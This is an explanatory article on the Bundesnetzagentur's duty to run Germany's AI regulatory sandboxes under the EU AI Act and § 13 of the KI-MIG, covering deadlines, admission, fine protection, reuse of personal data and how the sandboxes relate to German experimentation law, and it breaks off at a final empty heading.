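# The Bundesnetzagentur and Germany's AI regulatory sandboxes (KI-Reallabore)

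## What the EU AI Act requires of a national sandbox

The Bundesnetzagentur is Germany's federal regulator for energy, telecommunications, post and railways, and since July 2026 it has also been the country's main authority for the EU AI Act. The Act obliges every member state to provide at least one AI regulatory sandbox. The KI-MIG, the German law that names the AI Act authorities, assigns that task to the Bundesnetzagentur in § 13.

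The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or an AI component that keeps a lift safe. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider (the company or public body that develops it and markets it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements. For some products, an independent testing organisation, known as a notified body, must take part. Later, a market surveillance authority can inspect the system and order changes. Many of the requirements are new and broadly worded, so a small firm may not find out what they mean for its product until late in development. The purpose of an AI regulatory sandbox ("AI sandbox" for short, *KI-Reallabor* in German) is to settle such questions earlier.

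Article 3 of the Act defines an AI regulatory sandbox as a controlled framework set up by a competent authority. In it, providers and prospective providers can develop, train, validate and test an innovative AI system for a limited time, under supervision and according to an agreed plan. The sandbox may be physical, digital or a mixture, according to *Fostering innovation*, a Bundesnetzagentur web page for companies. The idea comes from financial regulation, where the UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced one of the first regulatory sandboxes in November 2015.

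The German name is easily confused with the wider term *Reallabor*, which means any time-limited, real-world trial of an innovation from which lawmakers hope to learn. A Reallabor need not involve AI, and it often relies on an experimentation clause, which lets an authority grant temporary exceptions from specified rules. EU member states agreed common principles for regulatory sandboxes in this broad sense on 4 December 2026, and The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reported the Council's statement that temporary exemptions can apply inside them. Articles 57 to 59 of the AI Act contain no general power to grant such exemptions. A participant in an AI sandbox receives advice, supervision and conditional protection from fines, but the rules stay in force. An AI sandbox also need not include testing in real-world conditions,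 which is the main purpose of a Reallabor.

### The deadline and the 2026 amendments

The original Article 57 required each national sandbox to be operational by 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, so German documents from the first half of 2026 give the earlier date, which was correct at the time. The Bundesnetzagentur's explanatory page also still gives that date. Naming an authority or announcing a programme does not meet the requirement that a sandbox be operational. A member state can, however, run its sandbox jointly with others or join an existing one that gives it equivalent national coverage.

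The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product safety laws in Annex I. If a country opens its sandbox on the last day allowed, providers of Annex III systems have four months before their duties begin, and the decision on admission may take three of those months. That is still more time than under the original timetable, when the sandbox and those duties would have started on the same day.

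The Omnibus added Article 57(3a), under which the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI supervision, may, but need not, set up an EU-level sandbox for systems under its exclusive supervision. These are mainly systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. A start-up that builds its product on another company's model will normally still use the national sandbox. The national duty is the same whether or not the AI Office sets up a sandbox.

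The remaining changes to Article 57 are smaller. If a project includes real-world testing, the sandbox plan must now contain the testing plan, so the participant doesn't need a separate document. The aim of faster market access now extends to small mid-caps, which are firms that have outgrown the EU definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME). The Omnibus also amended Article 58 to require the Commission's common rules to cover governance, including the role of data protection authorities.

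The wording of Article 59, on the reuse of personal data, did not change, but an amendment to Article 2 changed its reach. For high-risk AI in products under Section B of Annex I, which include cars and aircraft, Articles 57 to 59 now apply only to the extent that the relevant sector law has incorporated the AI Act's requirements. The Omnibus also moved machinery into Section B, and the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to make the corresponding machinery rules apply. Read literally, this means a German machine builder might not be entitled to use the national sandbox for a high-risk safety component in August 2027, even if the sandbox is open by then. It is not yet clear how strictly authorities will read the provision.

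### The Commission's implementing regulation

Article 58 leaves the detailed rules to an implementing act, a binding Commission measure that applies in all member states. The Commission published a draft on 2 December 2025 and, in its notice *Regulatory Sandboxes*, invited comments until 13 January 2026. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian register of EU legislation, lists the final version as Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487 of 10 November 2026, published the next day. National authorities thus had less than nine months between publication of the rules and the deadline for a working sandbox.

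The regulation covers every AI sandbox under the Act, including regional and sectoral ones. Its recitals, which explain its purpose but are not binding on their own, describe how the Commission expects selection, planning and exit to work. They also encourage pilot projects before a country has formally designated its authorities, something the Bundesnetzagentur had already begun in 2025.

### From application to exit report

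Any provider or prospective provider within the scope of the AI Act may apply, whatever its size, and Article 58 also allows joint applications with deployers (the organisations that will use the system) and other partners. Public bodies can take part too. The authority first checks eligibility and then selects among the eligible projects. According to the recitals that Europalov reproduces, it should consider:

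- the regulatory or practical difficulty that the project raises, such as an unclear legal requirement or the lack of a place to test
- how much the authority and the wider sector could learn from the case
- the benefit to the public and to EU policy
- how innovative the system is
- how mature the proposal is, given the authority's own capacity.

A project can be novel because it uses new technology, applies existing technology in a new field, or meets legal requirements in a new way. A technically impressive product that raises no open legal question is a weak candidate, because under the recitals participation should focus on legal uncertainty. An authority may add its own criteria if it can justify them, and it may temporarily focus on several strategically important sectors. This gives it considerable discretion, but applicants can appeal against its decisions on eligibility and selection.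 They have the right to be heard and to see the file, and the authority must give reasons.

Article 58 requires the common rules to ensure that applicants learn the decision within three months of applying. SMEs, which have fewer than 250 staff and stay within set financial limits, get priority if they meet the criteria and have a registered office or branch in the EU. SMEs and public bodies pay nothing unless the project causes exceptional costs, which the authority must tell them about in advance. Larger companies may have to pay, but no more than the actual cost of the service. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* noted that the draft already combined free access for SMEs with cost recovery from larger firms. Small mid-caps have priority in a future EU-level sandbox, but the recitals do not extend priority or free access to them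 in national ones, which is less than one might expect from the Omnibus.

After admission, the participant and the authority agree a sandbox plan. The Act's definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*, requires the plan to describe "the objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements" of the work. It should also name the safeguards against risk and the support the authority will give. The participant has to know and accept the terms before entering. Authorities should use document templates from the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states coordinate their application of the Act, and depart from them only where a project strictly needs it.

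During the project, the authority explains what the law requires and how the participant can comply. It also helps identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and check whether countermeasures work. If the project processes personal data, the competent data protection authority must take part in the sandbox and supervise that part of the project. Other regulators join when the project falls within their field. For tests in real-world conditions, the authority and the participant must agree on specific terms and safeguards. The length of participation depends on the complexity and scale of the project, and the authority can extend it.

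When participation ends, the authority must write an exit report on the activities, their results and what the parties learned. If the participant asks, it must also issue written proof of the activities the participant successfully carried out. Under the current text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the Commission and the Board may read an exit report only with the provider's agreement, and the report may be published only if both the provider and the authority explicitly consent. This protects trade secrets but limits shared learning. If a provider refuses, other companies have to rely on the annual report on the sandbox, which the authority must publish at least in summary.

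### Legal effects of taking part

Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take the exit report and the written proof "positively into account", to speed up the conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". According to the recitals of the implementing regulation, leaving the sandbox amounts neither to approval for the market nor to a presumption of conformity. A presumption, which the Act grants for compliance with official European technical standards, would oblige the assessor to treat a requirement as met until someone showed otherwise. A notified body must consider an exit report but may still reach a different conclusion.

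Authorities may not impose administrative fines on a sandbox participant for infringing the AI Act if the participant keeps to the sandbox plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection covers other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), only if the authority responsible for that law was actively involved in supervising the system and gave guidance on compliance. A company that discusses its training data only with the AI authority can therefore still be fined under the GDPR.

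This second protection may well matter more than the first. Article 2 of the AI Act already exempts most research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, so a sandbox participant has few occasions to breach the Act. The GDPR has no such exemption for product development. It is unclear why the sentence on AI Act fines refers only to "prospective providers" when the sentence before it, on liability, names both providers and prospective providers. The text also sets no end date for the protection, but a plan for a limited trial can hardly protect a company from fines for what it later does on the open market.

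Even when participants are protected from fines, they remain liable under EU and national law for damage that the experiment causes to third parties, however closely they followed the authority's advice. The authority also keeps its ordinary supervisory powers. Any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that emerges must be adequately mitigated. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority can temporarily or permanently suspend the testing or the participation, and must then inform the AI Office. Article 57 directs authorities to use their discretion, within the limits of the law, to support innovation, so a suspension is likely to come after attempts to fix the problem.

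Since participation is to carry the same legal effects throughout the EU, companies have a reason to look for the most lenient sandbox. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warned of this and of uneven resources among national authorities. The common selection criteria and templates partly address the first concern. Article 57 requires member states to provide sufficient resources but sets no minimum for staff or budget.

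### Reusing personal data under Article 59

Data protection law restricts the use of personal data to the purpose for which they were collected. A hospital that holds scans for treatment cannot simply pass them to a developer who wants to train a diagnostic system. Article 59 makes a limited exception that lets participants in the AI sandbox process personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, but only to develop, train and test certain AI systems there.

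The system must serve a substantial public interest in at least one of five areas: public safety and health; environmental and climate protection; sustainable energy; the safety and resilience of transport and critical infrastructure; or the quality of public administration and services. Private companies and public authorities can both qualify, but an ordinary advertising or recruitment tool would not. The personal data must also be necessary to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and the developer must show why anonymised, synthetic or other non-personal data would not be enough. This condition in effect limits Article 59 to high-risk systems.

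The participant must meet all of the safeguards. It must keep the data in a separate, protected environment that only authorised people can access. It must also monitor for high risks to the people concerned and be able to stop the processing if necessary. Personal data created in the sandbox may not leave it, and the participant may share the original data only as data protection law allows. The processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people whose data it uses, or weaken their rights. The participant must delete the data when participation ends or the retention period expires, keep logs for the duration of the project, and record how it trained and tested the system. A short summary of the project must appear on the competent authority's website, with an exception for sensitive operational data of police, border and asylum authorities.

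Processing data for criminal investigation and prosecution requires a specific basis in EU or national law in addition to Article 59. Article 59 also does not override laws that limit the use of certain data to expressly stated purposes. A German project that wants to reuse official records would first have to check whether the statute governing those records contains such a restriction.

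## What German law tells the Bundesnetzagentur to do

Germany was late in deciding who would run its sandbox. The AI Act required member states to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but the federal government sent its bill to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, only on 13 February 2026. The Bundestag passed it on 11 June. The law appeared in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt) on 28 July as the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) and took effect the next day. Its first article, the KI-MIG, covers innovation support in three sections: § 12 on advice and training, § 13 on AI sandboxes and § 14 on real-world tests outside them.

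### The four paragraphs of § 13

Paragraph 1 requires the Bundesnetzagentur to set up and run at least one AI sandbox in accordance with Articles 57 and 58 of the AI Act. It sets no date, so the deadline of 2 August 2027 comes only from EU law. It also does not specify which sectors the sandbox should serve or how many projects it should admit. Other "competent national authorities" may run AI sandboxes too. In the AI Act, that term covers market surveillance authorities and notifying authorities, which approve and monitor the testing organisations. BaFin, the federal financial regulator, could therefore open a sandbox for banks. A ministry with neither role could not rely on this provision.

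Paragraph 2 requires the agency to cooperate with every authority whose field the sandbox touches, including those that run their own sandboxes. Other authorities keep their supervisory powers under other laws. For personal data, the competent data protection authority assesses whether a project meets the conditions of Article 59, so the Bundesnetzagentur cannot decide alone that a developer may train a system on hospital records.

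The competent data protection authority depends on the participant. The BfDI mainly supervises federal bodies, while the Länder authorities supervise most private companies and the public bodies of their own Land. The Bundesnetzagentur will therefore have to deal with different authorities for different projects. Paragraph 2 sets no time limit for their assessment and no procedure for disagreements. Elsewhere, the KI-MIG does provide such a procedure: if the Bundesnetzagentur and the finance ministry cannot agree within a set period on enforcement against a federal tax authority, the ministry takes over the case.

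Paragraph 3 extends small firms' priority access to research institutions, universities and their spin-offs, provided they have a registered office or branch in the EU. They must meet the ordinary selection criteria, and the AI system must be the direct subject of an applied research and development project. Priority must also help the system reach the EU market more easily or quickly, so a university that wants to study an algorithm with no product in view gets no priority. Young spin-offs will usually qualify as small firms anyway, so the new rule mainly helps universities and research institutions. The law has no rule for who goes first when a small company and a university compete for the same place.

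Paragraph 4 authorises the Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation to regulate the details of the agency's sandboxes by ordinance, a binding rule that needs no vote in parliament. The ministry does not need the Bundesrat's consent, and it may delegate the power to the Bundesnetzagentur, which could then write the rules for its own sandboxes. The ordinance may cover matters such as operation, supervision and cooperation with other federal authorities, but only as far as Article 57 and the Commission's implementing rules make it necessary. The list does not mention cooperation with Länder authorities, which will handle many of the data protection questions.

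The ministry does not appear to have issued an ordinance by early December 2026. This need not delay the sandbox, because paragraph 4 allows an ordinance but does not require one before the sandbox opens. The Commission's implementing regulation dates only from 10 November, and until then the ministry could not have known exactly what was left to regulate.

### How the clause developed

The clause went through three main versions. The economics and justice ministries (BMWK and BMJ) wrote the first under the previous government, in a late 2024 draft titled *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*. The new digital ministry revised it in a draft of 11 September 2025 (BMDS, 2025). The third version, § 13 of the February 2026 cabinet bill (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, 2026), has the same wording as the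 final law.

| Subject | Late 2024 | September 2025 | February 2026 and final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sandboxes the agency must run | One | At least one | At least one |
| Others that may run one | Other authorities | Other authorities | Other competent national authorities under the AI Act |
| Data protection authorities | No specific role | No specific role | Assess the conditions of Article 59 |
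| Priority access in German law | Small firms and start-ups | Small firms and start-ups | Research institutions, universities and spin-offs |
| Guarantee of sufficient funds | Yes | No | No |
| Ordinance may implement | Articles 57 to 59 | Articles 57 to 59 | Article 57 and the Commission's rules |

The German text no longer gives small firms priority access to the sandboxes, but they still have it directly under Article 62 of the AI Act. The removal of the funding guarantee matters more, because the guarantee would have entitled the agency to enough money for its sandbox work. The agency now depends on the annual federal budget, although EU law still obliges Germany to provide adequate resources.

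The new role for data protection authorities followed criticism of the September 2025 draft. Hamburg's comments described their involvement as mandatory. But the ministry had already marked the wider rules on cooperation with these authorities as unfinished, so it may have planned the change anyway.

In June 2026 the Bundestag's digital committee left § 13 unchanged. Its report, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), records a motion in which the Greens asked to give special weight to sandbox projects that serve the common good. They also asked to examine whether police forces, the BfDI, civil society and trusted manufacturers could use AI sandboxes to develop lawful tools for digital police work. The governing CDU/CSU and SPD groups and the AfD rejected the motion. Public benefit is still one of the selection criteria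 in the Commission's implementing regulation, but German law gives it no extra weight.

In a resolution adopted alongside the law, the Bundestag (2026) asks the government to review regularly, as far as the budget allows, how efficient, effective and practical the Bundesnetzagentur's advisory services are. It expects the agency to develop indicators for this. The resolution does not mention AI sandboxes, but the review could reasonably include the guidance they offer, which is a large part of their service. The digital committee also plans to discuss how the law is applied twice a year with representatives of public administration, business, civil society and research.

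### Advice and tests outside the sandbox

Under § 12 of the KI-MIG, companies can get general information and guidance on the AI Act from the Bundesnetzagentur without joining a sandbox. The agency also runs training, commissions or carries out studies, and contributes to technical standards. It advises public bodies on whether a particular system counts as AI under the Act, or as high-risk. The responsible ministry must first sign an agreement with the agency and cover the necessary money and staff, and the agency then publishes the main reasons for its conclusion. Section 12 does not list such individual advice for companies, though its list of tasks is not exhaustive. The sandbox is the only place where the KI-MIG clearly provides for guidance tailored to a private company's difficult case.

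Section 14 covers providers that want to test a high-risk system with real users before putting it on the market, even if they have no unresolved legal question. The provider must submit a test plan to the market surveillance authority responsible for that kind of system. The authority must approve the test if it meets the conditions in Article 60 of the AI Act, which in most cases include informed consent from the people involved. If the provider hears nothing within 30 days after the authority receives the plan, the test counts as approved.

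No such rule applies to sandbox admission. The authority has three months to decide, and applicants are not admitted automatically if it fails to respond. A § 14 test is therefore quicker, but it does not include an exit report or the protection from fines that Article 57 gives sandbox participants.

The KI-Bundesverband (2026), an association of AI companies, welcomed the 30-day rule as a strong signal against delays that hold back innovation. Article 60 provides for approval by silence where national law recognises it, and Germany chose to use that option. The rule puts pressure on authorities with few AI specialists, because a test is approved if they do not respond to the application within 30 days.

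Under the 2024 and 2025 drafts of § 14, every test would have needed the Bundesnetzagentur's approval. The cabinet bill moved that decision to whichever authority supervises the system being tested. The committee then extended the section beyond the sensitive uses in Annex III of the AI Act to products in Section A of Annex I, because the Digital Omnibus had widened Article 60 in the same way.

### Who supervises the product later

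The agency that runs the sandbox is often not the one that checks the finished product. Under § 2, the Bundesnetzagentur is the market surveillance authority unless the law names another. The main divisions are:

- **Most Annex III systems**, such as recruitment software sold by a private company: the Bundesnetzagentur.
- **Products in Section A of Annex I**, such as toys and lifts: the federal or Länder authorities that already supervise those products.
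- **AI directly connected with regulated financial services**, such as a bank's credit scoring: usually BaFin.
- **High-risk AI for law enforcement, migration, border control, justice and democratic processes**: an independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur.
- **AI that public bodies of the Länder provide or use**: authorities that each Land designates.

A bank that leaves the Bundesnetzagentur's sandbox with a favourable exit report will later be supervised by BaFin, which did not write the report and may assess the facts differently. The cooperation duty in § 13(2) reduces this risk if the Bundesnetzagentur involves the later supervisor from the start, so it makes sense for participants to ask for this when negotiating the sandbox plan.

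The KI-MIG also set up a coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur to help authorities answer common legal questions consistently. The centre can support them on request and form a committee of federal and Länder authorities. According to the committee report, the exchange there is non-binding, so the Bundesnetzagentur cannot use that exchange to impose the view it took in a sandbox.

Public bodies gain less from taking part in a sandbox because Section 17 already rules out fines against them for breaches of the AI Act. A public university, for example, gains advice and an exit report but does not need the protection from these fines.

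### An example: a start-up with an AI medical device

A hypothetical start-up in Dresden makes software that marks suspicious areas on lung scans. The software is a high-risk system under the AI Act because a notified body must assess it as a medical device before sale. The start-up wants to train it on scans that a university hospital in Jena, in another Land, collected while treating patients.

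The division of responsibilities depends on how EU law classifies medical devices. The KI-MIG treats them as Section A products, since § 11(7) refers to medical device law in its rules on appeals against the product authorities named in § 2(2). The committee report says the Omnibus moves machinery to Section B and mentions no such move for medical devices. On that basis, Articles 57 to 59 apply in full to the start-up.

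The start-up applies to the Bundesnetzagentur and has priority as a small firm. If the agency admits it, the two agree on a sandbox plan. The agency should also involve the authority responsible for medical devices, because the project affects that authority's field.

The data protection authority of Saxony, where the start-up is based, assesses whether the planned use of the scans satisfies Article 59. It would ask, for instance, why anonymised images are not enough. The hospital needs its own legal basis for handing over the scans, which the authority in Thuringia assesses. Section 13(2) refers to "the competent" data protection authority in the singular and does not specify how two authorities should coordinate. The BfDI would be involved if the participant were a federal body, such as a military hospital.

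If the start-up then wants to test the software in a clinic as part of the sandbox, it would include the test in the sandbox plan and agree on the terms with the Bundesnetzagentur. Outside the sandbox, it would need approval from the medical device authority under § 14, and the 30-day rule would apply. Either way, it would also have to follow the separate rules for clinical studies in medical device law.

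Once the product is on sale, the medical device authority, rather than the Bundesnetzagentur, supervises compliance with the AI Act as well as with medical device law. This will usually be a Land authority. It can ask the Bundesnetzagentur's coordination centre for expertise, but it makes its own decisions. Under § 11(7), an appeal does not suspend an order covered by the relevant provision of medical device law, so the start-up would have to comply while it challenged the order in court.

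If the EU later moved medical devices to Section B, as it did with machinery, the start-up might no longer be entitled to use the sandbox, and § 2(2) would no longer assign the product to the medical device authority for AI Act purposes.

### What experts and associations said

Associations and researchers commented on different versions of the bill, and some of their points no longer fit the final text. Fraunhofer, an applied research organisation, commented on the ministry draft in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*. It saw a chance to bring research, business and regulation together in a "learning infrastructure" and offered scientific and technical help. That draft gave research institutions no priority in the sandbox, but under the final § 13(3), Fraunhofer's institutes can get priority for projects close to the market.

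In April 2026 the DIHK (2026), the umbrella organisation of the chambers of commerce and industry, objected that the bill concentrated on administration instead of lean structures and practical support for innovation, and that this would put companies off. The criticism is only partly fair to § 13, which creates a service for companies and imposes no new duties on them. It is a stronger criticism of how § 2 divides responsibilities, because the lung-scan start-up would have to deal with several authorities before it sold anything.

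The DIHK also wanted reviews that would reveal problems in time to correct them, and the committee added such reviews in § 19. The government must examine the structure of the authorities within 18 months and again within three years. The later review must consider companies' views on how practical and innovation-friendly the structure is. The first review is due by the end of January 2028. If the sandbox opens as late as the law permits, it will have been running for only about six months by then.

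Robert Kilian, a board member of the KI-Bundesverband, gave evidence at the Bundestag's hearing on 23 March 2026. His written statement, *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz* (Kilian, 2026), treated the sandbox as an instrument of innovation and linked it to an "integrated conformity path". Section 13 does not create a direct route from the sandbox into the conformity assessment, although the phrase suggests one. The only link is the duty under EU law to take the results positively into account, and German lawmakers could hardly have turned an exit report into a presumption of conformity on their own.

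The non-profit appliedAI Institute's *Wie können KI-Reallabore ihr Potenzial in der KI-Verordnung entfalten?* looked at AI sandboxes in general and argued that innovation needs computing power, data and institutions that can learn. The KI-MIG does little to ensure such learning. The EU rules require exit reports and annual reports, but § 13 does not require the agency or the ministry to examine what those reports imply for future law. The committee's majority voted down the Greens' motion, which would have given the coordination centre its own research budget for regulatory learning.

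### One agency as adviser and enforcer

For many systems, the Bundesnetzagentur will both advise the provider in the sandbox and police the product afterwards. A company may hesitate to reveal a weakness to an agency that can later order its product off the market. Officials who helped shape a product may also become reluctant to find fault with it.

The Weizenbaum-Institut's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* began its analysis of the 2025 draft with Article 70 of the AI Act, which requires national authorities to act independently, impartially and without bias. In the Bundestag committee, Die Linke doubted that the chamber for sensitive systems was independent enough, because its three members are the president and vice-presidents of the Bundesnetzagentur. Section 4 forbids the chamber to take instructions, and its staff answer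 only to its members, but the same three people can still lead both the chamber and the agency that runs the sandbox.

In committee, the CDU/CSU group responded to the general concern by saying that supervision and innovation are not opposed, and that the bill used existing structures instead of creating new bureaucracy. The 2024 draft had justified concentrating market surveillance in one agency on the more practical grounds that AI specialists are scarce and several authorities would compete for them. The same reasoning applies to advice. The AI Act also assigns sandboxes to competent authorities, so Germany could not simply have given the task to a purely advisory body.

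These are good reasons for using one agency, but they leave open what happens to information from the sandbox. Section 9(5) allows the authorities to exchange information, including trade secrets, where this is strictly necessary for their tasks, and to use it in their proceedings. The September 2025 draft required only that the exchange be necessary. Neither version makes an exception for what a company discloses in a sandbox. The protection from fines does not stop an authority from ordering changes to a product already on sale. The ministry could require separate sandbox and enforcement teams in its ordinance, or the agency could separate them voluntarily.

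## How the AI sandbox relates to German experimentation law and state sandboxes

The AI Act's duties still apply to projects in the AI sandbox, regardless of who supervises them. German experimentation law, by contrast, deals with trials that would break the law from the first day and can therefore go ahead legally only if an authority temporarily lifts a rule.

### How an experimentation clause works

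An experimentation clause is usually part of a sector law and specifies which authority may set aside which rules, the purpose of the trial and its time limit. All other rules continue to apply.

A well-known example is § 2(7) of the Passenger Transport Act (Personenbeförderungsgesetz). The act sorts services into fixed types, such as scheduled buses and taxis, but the clause lets the licensing authority allow an operator to depart from the act to test a new type of service, provided this does not conflict with public transport interests. Some app-based ride-pooling services operated under this clause before a 2021 reform created a category for them.

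The federal economics ministry has promoted Reallabore since a 2018 strategy, and on 15 October 2024 it published a draft of a general law on them. The BDI, the main federation of German industry, called the draft an important first step but said it fell well short, according to its entry in the Lobbyregister's *Reallabor-Gesetz* (2026). The government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Rahmenbedingungen für die Erprobung von Innovationen* (Bundesregierung, 2024) went to the Bundesrat that November but lapsed when an early election ended the parliamentary term. In May 2025 the new coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD introduced a bill with the same aim in the Bundestag, and the government sent the Bundesrat a parallel version under the same title as its 2024 bill (Bundesregierung, 2025). The government put the one-off cost to the administration at €2.68 million in both 2024 and 2025,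 nearly all of it at federal level.

### The Federal Experimentation Act

The coalition then rewrote its bill, and the digital ministry (BMDS) supplied draft text with a general experimentation clause for public administration. The Bundestag passed the new version on 25 June 2026, after a debate scheduled for half an hour (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Erprobung von Innovationen in Reallaboren*). The first article of the resulting law, the *Gesetz zur Stärkung des Innovations- und Wirtschaftsstandorts Deutschland durch Erprobungsfreiräume* (Bundestag, 2026), is the Federal Experimentation Act (Bundeserprobungsgesetz). Most of the other articles add experimentation clauses to existing laws.

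The Bundesrat had until 25 September 2026 to decide on the act. The Bundestag had changed the opening formula to require the Bundesrat's consent, which must be given explicitly. Neither that consent nor publication in the federal law gazette is confirmed, so readers need to check the gazette before relying on the new clauses. The act would take effect the day after publication.

Section 2 defines Reallabore as time-limited trials of innovative technologies, products, services, administrative procedures or approaches. Companies, researchers, public bodies or civil society groups carry them out under conditions that are as realistic as possible, with the competent authority involved, and the trials must be able to contribute to regulatory learning. Regulatory learning means finding out what effects the innovation has and then deciding on that evidence, as quickly as possible, whether to change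 the law. The definition in the May 2025 bill did not yet include administrative procedures.

The act does not mention AI sandboxes. An AI sandbox project with real-world testing could fit its definition of a Reallabor, which does not require suspending any rule. But the act's rules on approving, extending and reporting on Reallabore for new technologies apply only to trials under an experimentation clause. Section 13 of the KI-MIG is not such a clause, because it allows no departure from the law. A participant might still benefit from Section 8 of the act, under which the economics ministry offers advice and contacts to people who run Reallabore.

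### The general clause in § 3

Section 3 lets a ministry or a highest-level Land authority approve exceptions where no special clause applies. These exceptions can apply only to federal administrative rules on procedure, form, responsibilities, and the staffing and equipment of authorities, not to substantive law, which determines what people and companies must do. For example, a city could try replacing a signed paper application with an online one, but it could not waive the noise limit the applicant has to meet.

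The trial must also satisfy several conditions:

- It serves to make an administrative or approval procedure faster, simpler or more digital, and is likely to yield lessons that apply more widely.
- It still achieves the protective purpose of the rule from which it departs.
- It does not conflict with higher-ranking law or international treaties.
- It poses no danger to public safety and order that the authority cannot rule out by imposing conditions.
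- It does not weaken compliance with substantive law.
- It leaves taxes, levies and certain social insurance reporting duties untouched.

Only public bodies that apply federal law can request approval for a § 3 trial, so a start-up cannot. A federal authority applies to the ministry responsible for the rule. A Land authority applies to the highest Land authority in the field, which needs the federal ministry's agreement. The decision should come within three months, but a missed deadline does not count as approval. An approval lasts at most four years and can be extended once, by up to four more. Within six months of the trial's end, the federal ministry must examine whether to change the rule for everyone.

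Companies have to look to the special clauses, such as the new § 208a of the Telecommunications Act, which would give the Bundesnetzagentur a second kind of experiment to supervise. Network operators and telecommunications providers could ask it for exceptions from duties in Part 6 of that act, which governs radio frequencies, to test new technologies or procedures. An exception should normally last no more than two years. Under the general rules in § 7 of the Federal Experimentation Act, it can be extended up to twice for the same length of time, unless the sector law prevents this. A request for an extension counts as approved after one month.

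Two other clauses resemble the AI sandbox in subject or vocabulary. Under one, film and games rating bodies could try out automated rating systems with the approval of the federal agency for the protection of minors in the media. Under the other, health IT suppliers could obtain a certificate through a simplified "conformity assessment", but this German procedure does not replace the assessment that the AI Act requires.

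### The two instruments compared

| | AI sandbox | Reallabor under a special clause | Trial under § 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Articles 57 to 59 of the AI Act; § 13 KI-MIG | A clause in a sector law, such as § 208a | Federal Experimentation Act |
| Who sets it up | The Bundesnetzagentur or another competent AI Act authority | The applicant, with approval from the authority named in the clause | A public body, with approval from a ministry or highest-level Land authority |
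| Who can take part | Providers and prospective providers, with partners | Depends on the clause | Public bodies that apply federal law |
| Effect on the rules | The authority explains them; they stay in force | The authority suspends specified duties | The ministry or Land authority allows a different procedure, form or division of tasks |
| Protection from fines | Yes, under conditions | No separate protection | No separate protection |
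| Duration | Set in the sandbox plan and extendable | Set by the clause; under § 208a normally up to two years | Up to four years, plus up to four more |

A company that stays within an approved exception needs no protection from fines for breaking the suspended rule, because that rule does not bind it during the trial. In the AI sandbox, the company must still follow the rules, and Article 57 only removes the fine for breaking them.

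### Why German law cannot relax the AI Act or the GDPR

Both are EU regulations, so they apply directly in Germany and take precedence over conflicting national law. The Bundestag therefore could not release a company from, say, the AI Act's documentation duties. The general clause in § 3 covers only federal rules, is subject to higher-ranking law and excludes substantive duties. Section 208a likewise requires every exception to be compatible with EU law, and a new clause on testing the European digital identity wallet allows departures from German law only within directly applicable EU requirements.

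The GDPR leaves some matters to national law, particularly data processing by public bodies, and a German clause can set rules for these. For example, the act would let authorities send additional data, including personal data, to the federal register of basic company data during trials. This would create a national legal basis for certain processing, but it would not release the authorities from their other GDPR duties. A private developer that wants to reuse hospital scans for AI training still has to rely on Article 59 of the AI Act.

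German law can change the procedures that Germany itself added. In theory, the Bundesnetzagentur could ask the digital ministry to approve a § 3 trial of a simpler procedure under the KI-MIG. The trial could not leave out the data protection authority, because EU law requires its involvement.

The appliedAI Institute has argued for graduated regulatory flexibility for AI sandboxes, with priority for systems that are highly novel, legally uncertain and useful to society. Fixed rules are also likely to fit these systems worst. But only the EU legislature could grant flexibility on the AI Act's own duties. German lawmakers can offer it only for national rules that obstruct a sandbox project.

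### A project that needs both

Suppose a mobile network operator develops an AI system that shifts radio capacity between masts within seconds when part of the network fails. If the system is a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, it is high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act. The operator does not know how the Act's human oversight requirement applies to decisions that no human could review in time, and an AI sandbox is meant to answer this kind of question.

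A live test would also require the operator to use frequencies in a way that German frequency rules forbid. Neither advice nor a place in the sandbox would permit this, so the operator would need an exception under § 208a, if that clause is in force. The Bundesnetzagentur would decide on both the sandbox application and the exception, but under different laws and criteria. The exception would not relax the duty of human oversight. If EU spectrum rules also prohibited the test, the agency could not approve it.

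The agency has three months to decide on sandbox admission, but § 208a sets no deadline for the first decision on an exception. An operator that enters the sandbox before it has the exception may spend much of its agreed time waiting. An operator with no open questions about the AI Act could skip the sandbox and combine the exception with a real-world test under § 14 of the KI-MIG.

### The case for the act and its critics

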